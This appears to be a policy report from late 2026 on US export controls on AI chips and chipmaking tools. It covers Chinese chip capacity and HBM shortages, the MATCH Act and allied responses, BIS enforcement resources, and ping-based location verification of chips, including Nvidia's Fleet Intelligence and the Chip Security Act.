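| 120 exposures per wafer, all on these machines | 900,000 wafers |
| 80 large dies per wafer, 20% of them good | 14.4 million dies |
| Wafers needed for 1.6 million good dies | 100,000 |

On these assumptions, meeting Huawei's target would require about a ninth of the machines China bought in a single year. Even at a yield of 5%, it would require fewer than half of them.

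But the calculation measures what the machines could produce if their owners used them for nothing else. Chinese factories also need them for memory chips and for the older chips in cars and appliances. A 7-nanometre line also needs dozens of other kinds of machine, including etching and inspection machines that SMIC cannot easily buy. That helps explain why SMIC's 7-nanometre capacity is scarce despite the many lithography machines. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call this scarcity a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design skill.

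### Dies without memory

A finished AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as well as a processor die, and China is short of HBM. SemiAnalysis predicted in September 2025 that memory would limit Huawei's output in 2026. The House committee cites a forecast that Huawei would produce about 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if the shortage continued, down from 800,000 in 2025.

This is consistent with AEI's figure, which counts dies. Each 910C contains two dies, so 1.6 million dies would be enough for 800,000 chips. If Huawei had memory for only 300,000 chips, it would use 600,000 dies and have a million left over. Making more dies would not increase that year's output, but Huawei could store the extra dies and use them when it got more memory. It could also use them in chips with slower memory. Epoch AI's higher estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips in 2026 includes many chips of this kind.

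The limit may also differ between companies. A small designer that cannot get production time at SMIC is short of dies, while Huawei, which has priority for much of SMIC's advanced capacity, is more likely to run short of memory chips.

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, plans to start making HBM3E, a recent type of HBM, by the end of 2026. Only 20–30% of its output works, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, according to a Reuters report cited in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). In tests, CXMT's product performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

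The difference in yield may shrink quickly, because a stack fails if any of its layers fails. If CXMT raised the chance that each layer is good from 85% to 95%, for example, the share of eight-layer stacks that work would rise from 27% to 66%, more than doubling its output of working stacks.

The shortage is serious for now. Popa reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised their AI chip prices by 20–50% in September 2026 as memory costs rose, and that foreign HBM sells for several times its normal price through unofficial channels. In late November, Downing (2026) wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume. Huawei nevertheless ships chips with its own brand of HBM and has not named the manufacturer. The memory could come from a small Chinese production line or from older foreign stock, and which one it is would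 greatly affect next year's output.

Ball told Congress that Chinese factories use ASML's immersion machines to make all of their HBM and all of Huawei's domestic chips. Limits on those machines and their servicing would therefore affect both memory and dies. One notable gap is CXMT, which is subject to the controls on advanced production but was among the companies McGuire listed in November 2025 as missing from the Entity List. BIS added no companies to the list for the next year.

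### Chinese toolmakers and the EUV effort

China's long-term response is to make its own machines. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, and their share of the world market rose from 1.3% to 3.2%, according to the House committee. They are strongest in simpler equipment. McGuire estimated that a factory using only Chinese machines could make chips of about 90 nanometres, a generation that first went on sale in 2004.

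That estimate reflects the weakest link, but Chinese factories do not have to replace all their foreign machines at once. They can use a Chinese etching machine with an ASML scanner and keep foreign machines for the steps that Chinese ones cannot yet do. Patel and colleagues report that factories often install Chinese machines next to foreign ones and run the same tests on both to improve the Chinese version. Sales of foreign equipment can therefore help Chinese companies develop replacements for it.

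ASML argues the opposite. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that a proposed US law against more DUV sales would speed up China's development of competing machines, Zhang reports. Dassen may be right that losing ASML would give Chinese factories a stronger reason to buy untested local machines. But the Chinese government had already set a target for home-made immersion machines in 2015, and the House committee puts the three rounds of the government's main chip investment fund at about $100 billion.

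The most advanced known Chinese attempt at an immersion machine comes from Yuliangsheng, a company linked to the state-owned toolmaker SiCarrier. Yuliangsheng designed the machine for 28-nanometre chips, but SMIC has been testing it and using repeated exposures to make 7-nanometre ones. According to Financial Times sources cited by TrendForce in December 2025, the machine could in theory reach 5 nanometres, with much lower yields. Running it continuously in a factory is much harder than testing it, and CNAS expects commercial use to take years. If the machine succeeds, China could add 7-nanometre capacity without ASML.

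Chinese EUV machines are much further off. In December 2025, Reuters reported that China had built a prototype. CNAS expects commercial use in 2030 at the earliest and warns that Beijing has overstated such breakthroughs before. IAPS notes that ASML needed 17 years and €6 billion to turn EUV into a commercial product. Chinese engineers have the advantage of knowing that EUV works, but they lack ASML's suppliers, especially the German company Zeiss, which makes ASML's mirrors and lenses.

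Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives in 2026 that Washington believed a foreign EUV machine could be operating in China, according to a Bloomberg report described by Gore-Langton (2026) in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*. ASML denied it, and the public account rests on unnamed sources. A month later, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) wrote in *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* that no EUV machine had gone to China since 2019. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts and fills three Boeing 747s, so it would be far harder to smuggle than a server. A single machine would add little to China's chip production, but engineers who could take it apart might save years in developing their own.

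## The MATCH Act and the role of allied governments

China's advanced chip factories depend on Dutch and Japanese machines, so what American controls on chipmaking equipment can achieve depends on the Dutch and Japanese governments. A bill in the US Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would press allied governments to keep certain machines out of almost all of China. If they declined, it would apply US law to their companies' machines. In December 2026, congressional negotiators put a version of it into the annual defence bill.

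### What each country supplies

| Country | Main companies | What they make |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML, ASM International, Besi | Lithography machines, deposition machines, machines that bond chips together |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron, Nikon, Canon, Screen | Coating, etching and cleaning machines, some lithography machines |
| Germany | Zeiss, Trumpf | Optics and lasers for ASML's machines |
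| South Korea | Hanmi, Semes | Bonding machines for stacked memory, cleaning machines |
| United States | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA | Deposition, etching and inspection machines |

The United States can block a sale by itself only where American companies have no close foreign rival, as with some of KLA's inspection machines. Where Tokyo Electron sells something similar, an American ban mostly moves the order to Japan. No American company makes advanced lithography machines.

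### How allied rules differ from American ones

Japan has required export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. The Netherlands began requiring licences for ASML's better immersion machines in September 2023, for the NXT:1970i and 1980i a year later, and for some measuring and inspection machines in April 2025. Both governments list particular machines, consider applications case by case, and do not single out China in their rules.

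American rules also restrict exports based on the buyer and the intended use, and they cover servicing. BIS's 2024 rule on foreign-made machines exempts Japan and the Netherlands, so a Japanese company can generally send an etching machine to SMIC's advanced production lines, along with engineers to maintain it, while an American rival would need a licence.

Governments usually settle such differences in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agrees on common lists of weapons and civilian goods with military uses. It decides by consensus, so Russia, a member, can veto any new entry. Since 2024, some members have therefore added controls to their national lists without waiting for consensus. Removing Russia would not solve the problem, because the arrangement leaves licensing to each government. Even if members added an immersion machine to the common list, the Dutch government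 could still license its export to Shanghai.

### What the bill would keep out of China

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) sets out the details of the scheme. The bill's sponsor, Republican Michael Baumgartner, offered it in committee in April. The negotiated text of 8 December appears to have the same basic structure. However, the South Korean newspaper 부산일보's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire told Reuters the negotiated text's equipment controls were weaker than the original ones. Some of the April provisions may therefore be weaker in the final bill.

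The April text has two kinds of control. One covers "key chokepoint" equipment anywhere in China, meaning machines and parts that no Chinese company makes in large numbers at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Officials would review the list of this equipment every year, so an item could be removed if Chinese companies caught up. Some items would stay on the list regardless, including everything in BIS's main entry for advanced chipmaking equipment.

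Immersion lithography machines are also on the permanent list. The bill takes BIS's existing entry for the less accurate ones and removes the limit on alignment error, leaving a resolution test that covers machines able to print features of 45 nanometres or less. By the formula given earlier, with a k1 of 0.25, an immersion machine can print 36-nanometre features, while a dry DUV machine with a numerical aperture of 0.93 can print features no smaller than 52 nanometres. The bill would thus cover the NXT:1965i and the 1980i but apparently not ASML's dry machines.

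The December text also names immersion machines and adds advanced machines for hybrid and thermocompression bonding, according to the Busan Ilbo. Memory makers use thermocompression bonding to build HBM stacks. Besi of the Netherlands and Hanmi of South Korea are leading suppliers of bonding machines, so the bill may affect them as well as ASML.

The other kind of control covers nearly everything sent to particular sites, including Chinese factories that make advanced chips and all Chinese toolmakers' sites. A listed Chinese toolmaker can currently buy a Japanese pump in place of an American one. Under the April text, the Japanese pump would also need a licence if it contained any controlled American part, or even a chip made with American technology.

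Both controls exempt factories that exist when the act becomes law and still belong to a company from outside China. A similar exemption from the country-wide controls in the December text should protect the Chinese plants of Samsung and SK Hynix. A new plant would not qualify, and an extension to an existing one could cause a dispute.

### What happens if an ally refuses

The April text gives allies 240 days to adopt equivalent controls, with one possible 60-day extension. If they do not, the Commerce Department has to extend US controls to their machines. It could do this by applying the foreign direct product rule directly, removing allies' existing exemptions, or restricting the use of American parts that the machines need. BIS would also write to the heads of foreign toolmakers about their obligations and the penalties.

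When a foreign machine bound for China contains American parts, US law normally covers it on that basis only if the controlled parts make up more than 25% of its value. The bill lowers that threshold to zero. It also presumes that any chips inside a machine were made with American technology or equipment, which would cover almost any modern machine, even one with no American parts.

The act also gives American toolmakers some protection. One clause states that nothing in the act directs officials to impose controls on American companies that allied companies do not face in practice. If an ally adopts the rules, Washington may lift its own controls on that country's machines, but must restore them if the ally weakens its rules or starts granting licences too freely.

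### One machine and one service visit

Suppose a Chinese maker of car chips orders an NXT:1980i from ASML. ASML now needs a Dutch licence, which the Dutch government can grant because the factory makes older chips. ASML doesn't need an American licence, because BIS controls this model only for advanced factories.

Under the MATCH Act, the Netherlands would have to adopt a policy of normally refusing that licence. Otherwise, ASML would need an American licence, subject to a presumption of denial. ASML could hardly argue that the machine is purely Dutch, because its subsidiary Cymer makes light sources for these machines in San Diego. ASML could still ship the same machine to an existing SK Hynix plant in China.

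Suppose a Dutch engineer flies out to recalibrate a 1980i on SMIC's most advanced production line. Unlike an American colleague, the engineer does not need a US licence for the visit. The April text would require a licence for both, with a presumption of denial. It defines servicing to include remote help, training and troubleshooting, so talking a technician through a fault by phone would count. The engineer would also need a licence to work at the car-chip factory, but without that presumption.

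Servicing a chipmaking machine is legally harder to control than selling it. The bill directs BIS to consider using its rule that bars people from servicing an item when they know of a violation. If ASML sold the machine lawfully in 2022, however, there may be no violation. BIS would have a stronger legal basis for restricting replacement parts that contain American components. If the Dutch government refused to allow the servicing, that would be simpler than either approach, which is one reason Washington would prefer to have its cooperation.

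### What changed between versions

Baumgartner introduced the original bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 2 April. The table compares it with the version he offered to the committee later that month.

| | Original bill | April committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
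| Licence applications | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Chinese chipmakers singled out | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, by reference to an earlier law and only if already restricted |
| Links to those companies | Covers affiliates, joint ventures and research partners | No equivalent clause |
| Comparison with Chinese machines | Fixed on the day the act becomes law | Officials can update it |
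| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

The original also listed 15 Chinese companies, ten of them toolmakers, in its opening statement of Congress's views. The later text names none of them, but it would still cover a Huawei-linked factory for making advanced chips. The committee amended the text again and approved it 36 to 8 on 22 April, according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service.

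ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* expects the act to make US policy on these machines "almost immutable", even though it would expire after five years. That is a long time compared with rules that a president can reverse quickly. But immersion machines can last for 30 years, so Congress would have to renew the act several times to cover the life of a machine.

In the December text, negotiators restored the original deadline, which gives the Commerce Department 150 days to issue the rules. If the president signed the bill on 31 December, the deadline would be 30 May 2027.

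### Status in December 2026

The House passed its defence bill on 22 July. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, five days after Tim Scott of the Senate Banking Committee approved including the export control bills. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes the bills' momentum partly to anger at Nvidia, although the MATCH Act concerns machines that Nvidia does not make.

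The act was not certain to get that far. The Dutch technology publication IO+ reported in *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, had said the act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027. Neither chamber had passed the negotiated text by 9 December.

### Supporters and opponents

Lawmakers had already asked the administration for country-wide controls in February 2026. The MATCH Act has sponsors from both parties, including Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), from Congressman Michael Baumgartner's office, presents the bill as a way to close "critical gaps". Supporters mainly argue that controls on named factories are too easy to get round.

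American toolmakers have mixed interests in the MATCH Act. They would lose fewer orders to Japanese and Dutch rivals, but they would also lose some Chinese customers they can still supply. China accounted for about 30% of Applied Materials' sales ($8.5 billion) in the year to October 2025 and about a third of Lam's ($6.2 billion) in the year to June 2025.

Tokyo Electron depended even more on China, which accounted for about 40% of its sales, or nearly $7 billion, in the year to March 2025. Much of its equipment coats, etches and cleans wafers, so its losses would depend on how many ordinary machines the final controls covered.

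Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue, or about $7.5 billion at 2025 levels, so the $9 billion estimate probably assumes some growth and the loss of nearly all its Chinese business. The loss should be smaller if ASML can still sell dry machines and supply foreign-owned factories. ASML calls such restrictions counterproductive.

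The Dutch government objects to the principle as well as the cost. It called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). IO+ reports that Prime Minister Jetten and Trade Minister Sjoerdsma promised to do "everything in their power" to stop the bill. Sjoerdsma planned talks in Washington on 9 and 10 December. EU Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič also wants allies to decide on such restrictions together.

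The Dutch reasonably complain that the United States would set the policy, while Dutch and Japanese companies would lose sales and their governments would risk Chinese retaliation. Under the April text, US officials would assess what incentives allies might need, but the text provides no money for those incentives.

### Chinese retaliation

In July, Beijing called the three export control bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China has followed earlier controls on chipmaking machines with restrictions of its own. In July 2023, three days after the Dutch published their rules, it announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In December 2024, it banned sales of both to the United States, one day after BIS issued new controls on machines and memory.

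China's rare earth rules of October 2025 copied the American method of controlling products made abroad. They would have required a Chinese licence for some foreign products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. China would have reviewed applications connected with advanced chips individually. It suspended the rules a month later as part of the trade truce, but could bring them back if the MATCH Act becomes law.

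Such rules could hurt allies more than the United States. Japan's car industry needs rare earth magnets, and in 2024 Toyota reportedly warned the Japanese government that China might cut off minerals if Japan tightened controls on chipmaking machines. In 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory. European carmakers soon ran short of simple chips, and the Dutch government suspended the order it had used to take control.

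### Whether threats bring allies along

Supporters of the act expect the threat of American jurisdiction to make allies adopt the rules themselves, while critics expect it to make foreign toolmakers stop using American parts. Events in 2023 and 2024 offer some evidence about both predictions.

The closest precedent involves two ASML lithography machines, the NXT:1970i and 1980i. In October 2023, BIS brought these machines under US law when they were going to advanced Chinese factories, by removing the minimum American content required for US jurisdiction. This rule did not apply if the exporting country had put the machines on its own control list. The Netherlands did so in September 2024 and could then decide on the licences itself.

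This is roughly how the MATCH Act is supposed to work, and it suggests that a narrow threat can succeed within a year. But the Dutch government took over the licensing without agreeing to refuse every sale, and Chinese orders for the 1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The MATCH Act would require much more, because it would end most of those sales.

A broader threat in mid-2024 achieved less. US officials reportedly warned the Dutch and Japanese that they might apply the foreign direct product rule to machines and servicing. When BIS published its rule that December, it exempted both countries. The Netherlands later added some inspection machines to its control list, but neither country stopped its engineers from servicing advanced Chinese factories. The allies may have concluded that they could wait out such warnings. The MATCH Act would make that harder because it would leave US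 officials little choice once the deadline passes.

There is little public sign that ASML or Tokyo Electron removed American parts in response to either threat. Two years is too short to tell, since redesigning a lithography machine takes much longer. The satellite industry has had more time to respond to US controls. After the United States put commercial satellites under its arms export rules in 1999, a European manufacturer developed satellites without the controlled American parts and launched several from China.

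Toolmakers would find it harder to escape this way. They would have to replace American parts and also find chips made without American technology or equipment, which hardly any factory outside China could supply. ASML also makes about four-fifths of its sales outside China, many of them to customers that depend on American technology. It is therefore unlikely to defy US law for the remaining fifth. A small Japanese pump maker with no American customers has less to lose, so it might drop its American suppliers or ignore the rule, and BIS would struggle to find out.

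The threat will therefore probably work best on lithography machines, where the United States has strong leverage over one large company. It looks much weaker for ordinary parts and service visits, where BIS would need Dutch and Japanese officials to do most of the checking. Those officials will be less eager to help if Washington has overruled their governments.

Even if the allies comply on time, Chinese factories could stock up before the deadline. At the 2024 rate of 90 immersion machines a year, they could buy another 37 in 150 days. On the cautious assumptions used earlier, those machines could print about 370,000 7-nanometre wafers a year if their owners used them for nothing else.

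## Checking where chips are after sale: inspectors and location verification

The US government has two main ways to check whether a server sent abroad is still with its declared buyer. An official can visit the data centre, or the chips can send back evidence of their location. BIS has so far relied on visits but has few people to make them. Nvidia has begun to require some foreign customers to use tracking software, and a bill in Congress would require some kind of check on every advanced chip sent abroad.

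### BIS's staff and budget

Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the bureau's enforcement officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle" (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The enforcement figures in the table are Kessler's, and the bureau-wide totals come from Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. Fiscal 2026 ended in September, and Congress decides how much of the 2027 request to grant.

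| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole bureau | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

Mondaq describes the request as adding 1,077 positions, but that is probably the total for the whole bureau, because the increases listed in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* add up to only 425.

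BIS has already grown. Its enforcement unit had $87 million in fiscal 2025, according to Peters (2026) in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*. In June 2025, BIS had 12 export control officers abroad, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* counts 247 enforcement staff and officers in nine foreign locations. That is fewer than Kessler's 299 positions, perhaps because some were vacant.

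Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter. At that rate, it takes in as much in a little over two hours as BIS spends on enforcement in a year. Much of that revenue comes from sales that hardly need inspecting, such as those to Microsoft's or Google's American data centres. But if a quarter of the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell in 2026 went abroad, they would fill about 184,000 eight-chip servers, or more than 7,000 for each of BIS's 25 officials overseas. Those officials also have to watch aircraft parts, sensors, chemicals and everything else on the control list.

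CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, which is more than BIS's enforcement budget even after the increase.

Licensing has its own staff and delays. An application typically took a month or more in 2023, but thousands stalled in mid-2025, and exporters complained of the longest waits in decades. The 2027 request would add 38 engineers and technical experts for licensing. The administration wrote it before the November rule required licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, so 38 may not be enough. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last done bureau-wide planning in 2016. Without a plan, Congress cannot easily tell whether 669 enforcement positions is the right number.

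### What an inspection can show

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls its visits end-use checks. Some take place before officials grant a licence, to see whether the buyer is a real business, and others after delivery, to see whether the goods are there. The bureau's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) calls these checks a "critical element" of its efforts. In the early 2020s the bureau completed somewhat more than a thousand a year across all goods and countries.

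An inspector on a short visit to a data centre can reliably detect a large diversion without checking every server, but may well miss a small one. If 10% of the servers are missing and the inspector picks 30 serial numbers at random from the delivery records, the chance that at least one of the 30 is missing is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If only 1% are missing, 30 checks have a 26% chance of finding a missing server, and reaching 95% takes about 300 checks.

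This works only if the delivery records are complete and each serial number is on the right machine. The completeness of the records was in dispute in Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed, and in the Super Micro case serial numbers were allegedly put on dummy servers. Watching the servers run is a better check. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips also contain a secret key that can produce a digital signature, so an inspector could have each sampled chip sign a random number. A dummy could not do that, and a chip carrying another chip's label would produce the wrong signature.

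Inspectors also need to arrive without much warning. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that nuclear inspectors use random or short-notice visits because owners with more notice could move incriminating objects. But US officials have no right to enter a building in Malaysia without the owner's consent and usually the local government's, and asking for it gives the owner notice. A seller could write a right of access into the contract, and BIS could make it a condition of a licence.

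Even a surprise visit shows only where the servers are that day. They could be moved the next week, or stay in place while a customer in Shenzhen uses them remotely. The inspector would need the data centre's login and billing records to find out about that customer.

Nvidia has also sent its own field inspectors to customers in Asia and cut its list of authorised buyers there, according to a report described in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*. These visits cost the government nothing, but Nvidia profits from the sales it is checking. BIS can give companies a stronger reason to check by penalising them for what happens after delivery. Peters cites Exyte Management, which BIS fined $1.5 million for failing to stop goods from passing to listed companies inside the same country.

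### The CNAS proposals

CNAS made six recommendations against chip smuggling in June 2025. Companies and the government have acted on some of them, mostly in part.

| Recommendation | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chip companies check customers more thoroughly and report to BIS | Partly adopted: Nvidia has expanded its checks, and American buyers in five countries can avoid a licence if exporters send monthly reports |
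| Companies notify BIS of every export, reexport and change of owner | Not adopted worldwide, though licence applications give BIS much of this information for five countries |
| Chip designers add location verification in software | Partly adopted by Nvidia, with a bill pending |
| Intelligence agencies collect and share information on smugglers | No public sign of the joint analysis team that CNAS proposed |
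| Congress authorises rewards for informants and private lawsuits | The Senate has passed a bill on rewards |
| Congress gives BIS $313 million for fiscal 2026 | BIS got $235 million, just over a third of the proposed increase |

CNAS expects extra enforcement money to pay for itself through fines, and recent results support this. Peters reports that in fiscal 2025 the enforcement unit had a budget of $87 million and obtained $192 million in penalties, more than $81 million in criminal forfeitures and $5 million in restitution. But a few large cases can account for much of such a total. Peters mentions one penalty of $95 million, against the design-software company Cadence. Fines also come mostly from established companies with assets in the United States, so they are a poor measure of how much smuggling an extra inspector in Bangkok would stop.

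**Rewards for informants.** The Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May 2026, according to Senator Warner's office (*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026), but it does not appear to have become law. CNAS based its proposal to reward informants on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays them 10–30% of the penalty and has awarded more than $2.2 billion since 2011. At the same rates, an employee who exposed a scheme the size of Applied Materials' unlawful shipments could earn $25–76 million.

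More tips would be of limited use to BIS, which already has more leads than it can follow. CNAS proposes letting informants sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. This would help because the informants' lawyers would do some of the work of BIS agents, but they might also bring weak cases against companies that would rather settle than fight.

**Higher penalties.** The maximum civil fine is now twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000 (adjusted for inflation), whichever is higher. Peters told Congress that this is too little and compared it with about $1.2 million per violation for arms exports. Raising the fixed amount to that level would increase the maximum only for deals below $600,000, the price of one or two AI servers. For larger deals, Congress would have to raise the multiple. If the maximum were four times the transaction's value, a server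 maker with a 12% margin would lose money on average once its chance of paying the maximum fine exceeded 3%, compared with 6% under the current rule.

But BIS rarely imposes the maximum. Seagate's fine for selling to Huawei was about 27% of the value of the sales. At that rate, the same server maker would still expect to profit unless its chance of being fined was above 44%. The fines BIS imposes probably matter more than the maximum, and they have gone up. Kessler reports total penalties of $324 million in 2025, compared with $16 million in 2024, and Applied Materials paid the legal maximum in February 2026. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* says Peters supports giving BIS ten years to bring a case instead of five, which would help with schemes discovered late.

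If companies had to notify BIS whenever a chip changed owner, BIS would have a register of who holds each chip and where. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 would fill about 740,000 servers, a small number to track compared with the more than 250 million vehicles that American states register.

A register would let BIS add up a buyer's orders from different server makers, and inspectors would no longer depend on the buyer for a list of chips to look for. It would contain only what companies chose to report, and a smuggler would report nothing. But a missing chip would still be registered to its last declared owner, who would have to explain where it went. This would give honest owners a strong reason to report their sales.

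### How a chip can show where it is

Location verification uses the time that a message takes to reach a chip and come back. It works roughly like this:

1. A trusted server at a known address, called a landmark, sends the chip a "challenge", a random number that it has not used before.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature.
3. The landmark checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, which confirms which chip answered, and notes how long the reply took.
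4. The time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark.

Light in an optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most about 100 kilometres of distance:

maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's signed reply after 4 milliseconds. The chip is at most 400 kilometres away. The nearest Chinese province, the island of Hainan, is about 1,950 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there or anywhere on the mainland. A reply from Hainan would take at least 19.5 milliseconds, even through a straight cable.

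Microwaves, lasers and newer hollow fibres carry signals faster than ordinary fibre, at close to 300,000 kilometres a second, the speed of light in a vacuum. To be safe, a verifier could allow 150 kilometres per millisecond of round-trip time. The chip in the example could then be up to 600 kilometres away, which still rules out China.

The margin is smaller for landmarks closer to the Chinese border:

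| Landmark | Approximate distance to mainland China | Reply must arrive within (ordinary fibre) | Reply must arrive within (fastest possible link) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1,950 km | 19.5 milliseconds | 13 milliseconds |
| Bangkok | 800 km | 8 milliseconds | 5.3 milliseconds |
| Hanoi | 130 km | 1.3 milliseconds | 0.9 milliseconds |

The response time also includes the time the chip needs to compute its signature. A chip in Singapore would still have plenty of time to respond, and one in Bangkok would probably have enough, but a chip that really is in Hanoi might fail every time. BIS would need other evidence there, such as visits.

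### What the timing leaves open

The test can rule out China as a chip's location but cannot confirm it. A reply after 30 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen, or from a server in Singapore with a slow connection. Indirect cable routes, network queues and signing all add delay, which makes a chip look farther away than it is, never closer. The landmark can therefore repeat the test many times and keep the fastest reply.

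The test also doesn't give an address. A 4-millisecond reply to Singapore could come from Johor, Kuala Lumpur or parts of Sumatra, so a chip could move from its declared owner to another company in the region and still pass. That would matter under the November 2026 rule, which requires a licence for such transfers in Malaysia and Indonesia.

A smuggler could not defeat the check by putting a computer in Singapore that forwards each challenge to a chip in Shenzhen and passes back the signature. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds on any link. Private networks that disguise a user's location on the internet fail for the same reason.

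Copying the secret key is a much more serious threat. With a copy of the key, an ordinary computer in Singapore could answer promptly while the real chip worked in China. Manufacturers keep such keys in protected circuits, but skilled attackers with physical access have extracted secrets from many commercial devices. If every chip has a different key and each extraction takes a specialist several days, a smuggler with 10,000 chips would need tens of thousands of days of specialist work. But a software flaw could expose the keys of a whole generation of chips at once, and the checks would then provide little assurance until the manufacturer fixed it. The landmarks also need protection, since an attacker who controlled one could falsify its times.

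A chip may also fail to reply, either because smugglers have disconnected it from the landmarks or because it has broken, is sitting in a storeroom, or belongs to a bank that keeps its computers off the internet. Suppose each of 10,000 chips has to reply once a month and 300 do not. BIS would still have to find out why, but it would have 300 chips to look for instead of 10,000, and a last known address for each. It would also learn of a problem within about a month, whereas the arrest in the case against Greg Lui came almost two years after the last alleged shipments.

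### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 and at first made it optional for customers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes a small program that runs on the customer's servers and gathers data on the chips' health, integrity and inventory. The system combines these data with communication delays to estimate where the chips are. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool is free and open source and can check the chips' integrity cryptographically.

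On 30 November 2026, the day before Jensen Huang's interview in the House, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The tool covered just over 100,000 chips at the time, less than 2% of the number Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell in 2026 and fewer than Megaspeed had imported by November 2025. Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers' sites and created several senior posts, including a chief compliance officer who will report to both Huang and the board.

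The requirement should have the most effect in Southeast Asia, where many neoclouds have grown quickly and now need US licences for new chips. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the American rules had added a layer of compliance for customers who had already passed proper screening. He said the company would still adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval for chips.

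The tool's usefulness will depend on a few details. Nvidia says it lets customers verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits", which suggests that BIS may see the results only when it asks. If the customer's own software measures the delay and the chip does not sign each timed reply, a dishonest customer could alter the results. The tool's usefulness also depends on whether Nvidia cuts off customers whose chips stop responding. The requirement applies to neoclouds, so resellers and companies that buy servers for their own use could still order chips without the tool.

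### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require checks like these by law. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced it in May 2025. Rehman quotes the main clause of the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. It would require the Commerce Secretary, within a year of enactment, to mandate a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow, as far as practicable, reliable checks on whether the chip has been illegally diverted.

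That does not necessarily mean tracking. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier version, lists the kinds of mechanism that would count:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic certificates from a company with its headquarters in the United States, or its subsidiary, that keeps continuous and secure control of the chips
- "ping-based location verification" through a trusted landmark server
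- other mechanisms that the Secretary approves

Rehman writes that the March version also offers about four options and leaves the choice to the Commerce Department. The certificates make sense for Amazon or Microsoft, which run their own data centres and have a lot to lose by lying. Periodic audits would be a weak choice for an unfamiliar reseller, as the Super Micro case suggests. The act could therefore lead to anything from monthly cryptographic checks on every chip to an annual visit arranged in advance.

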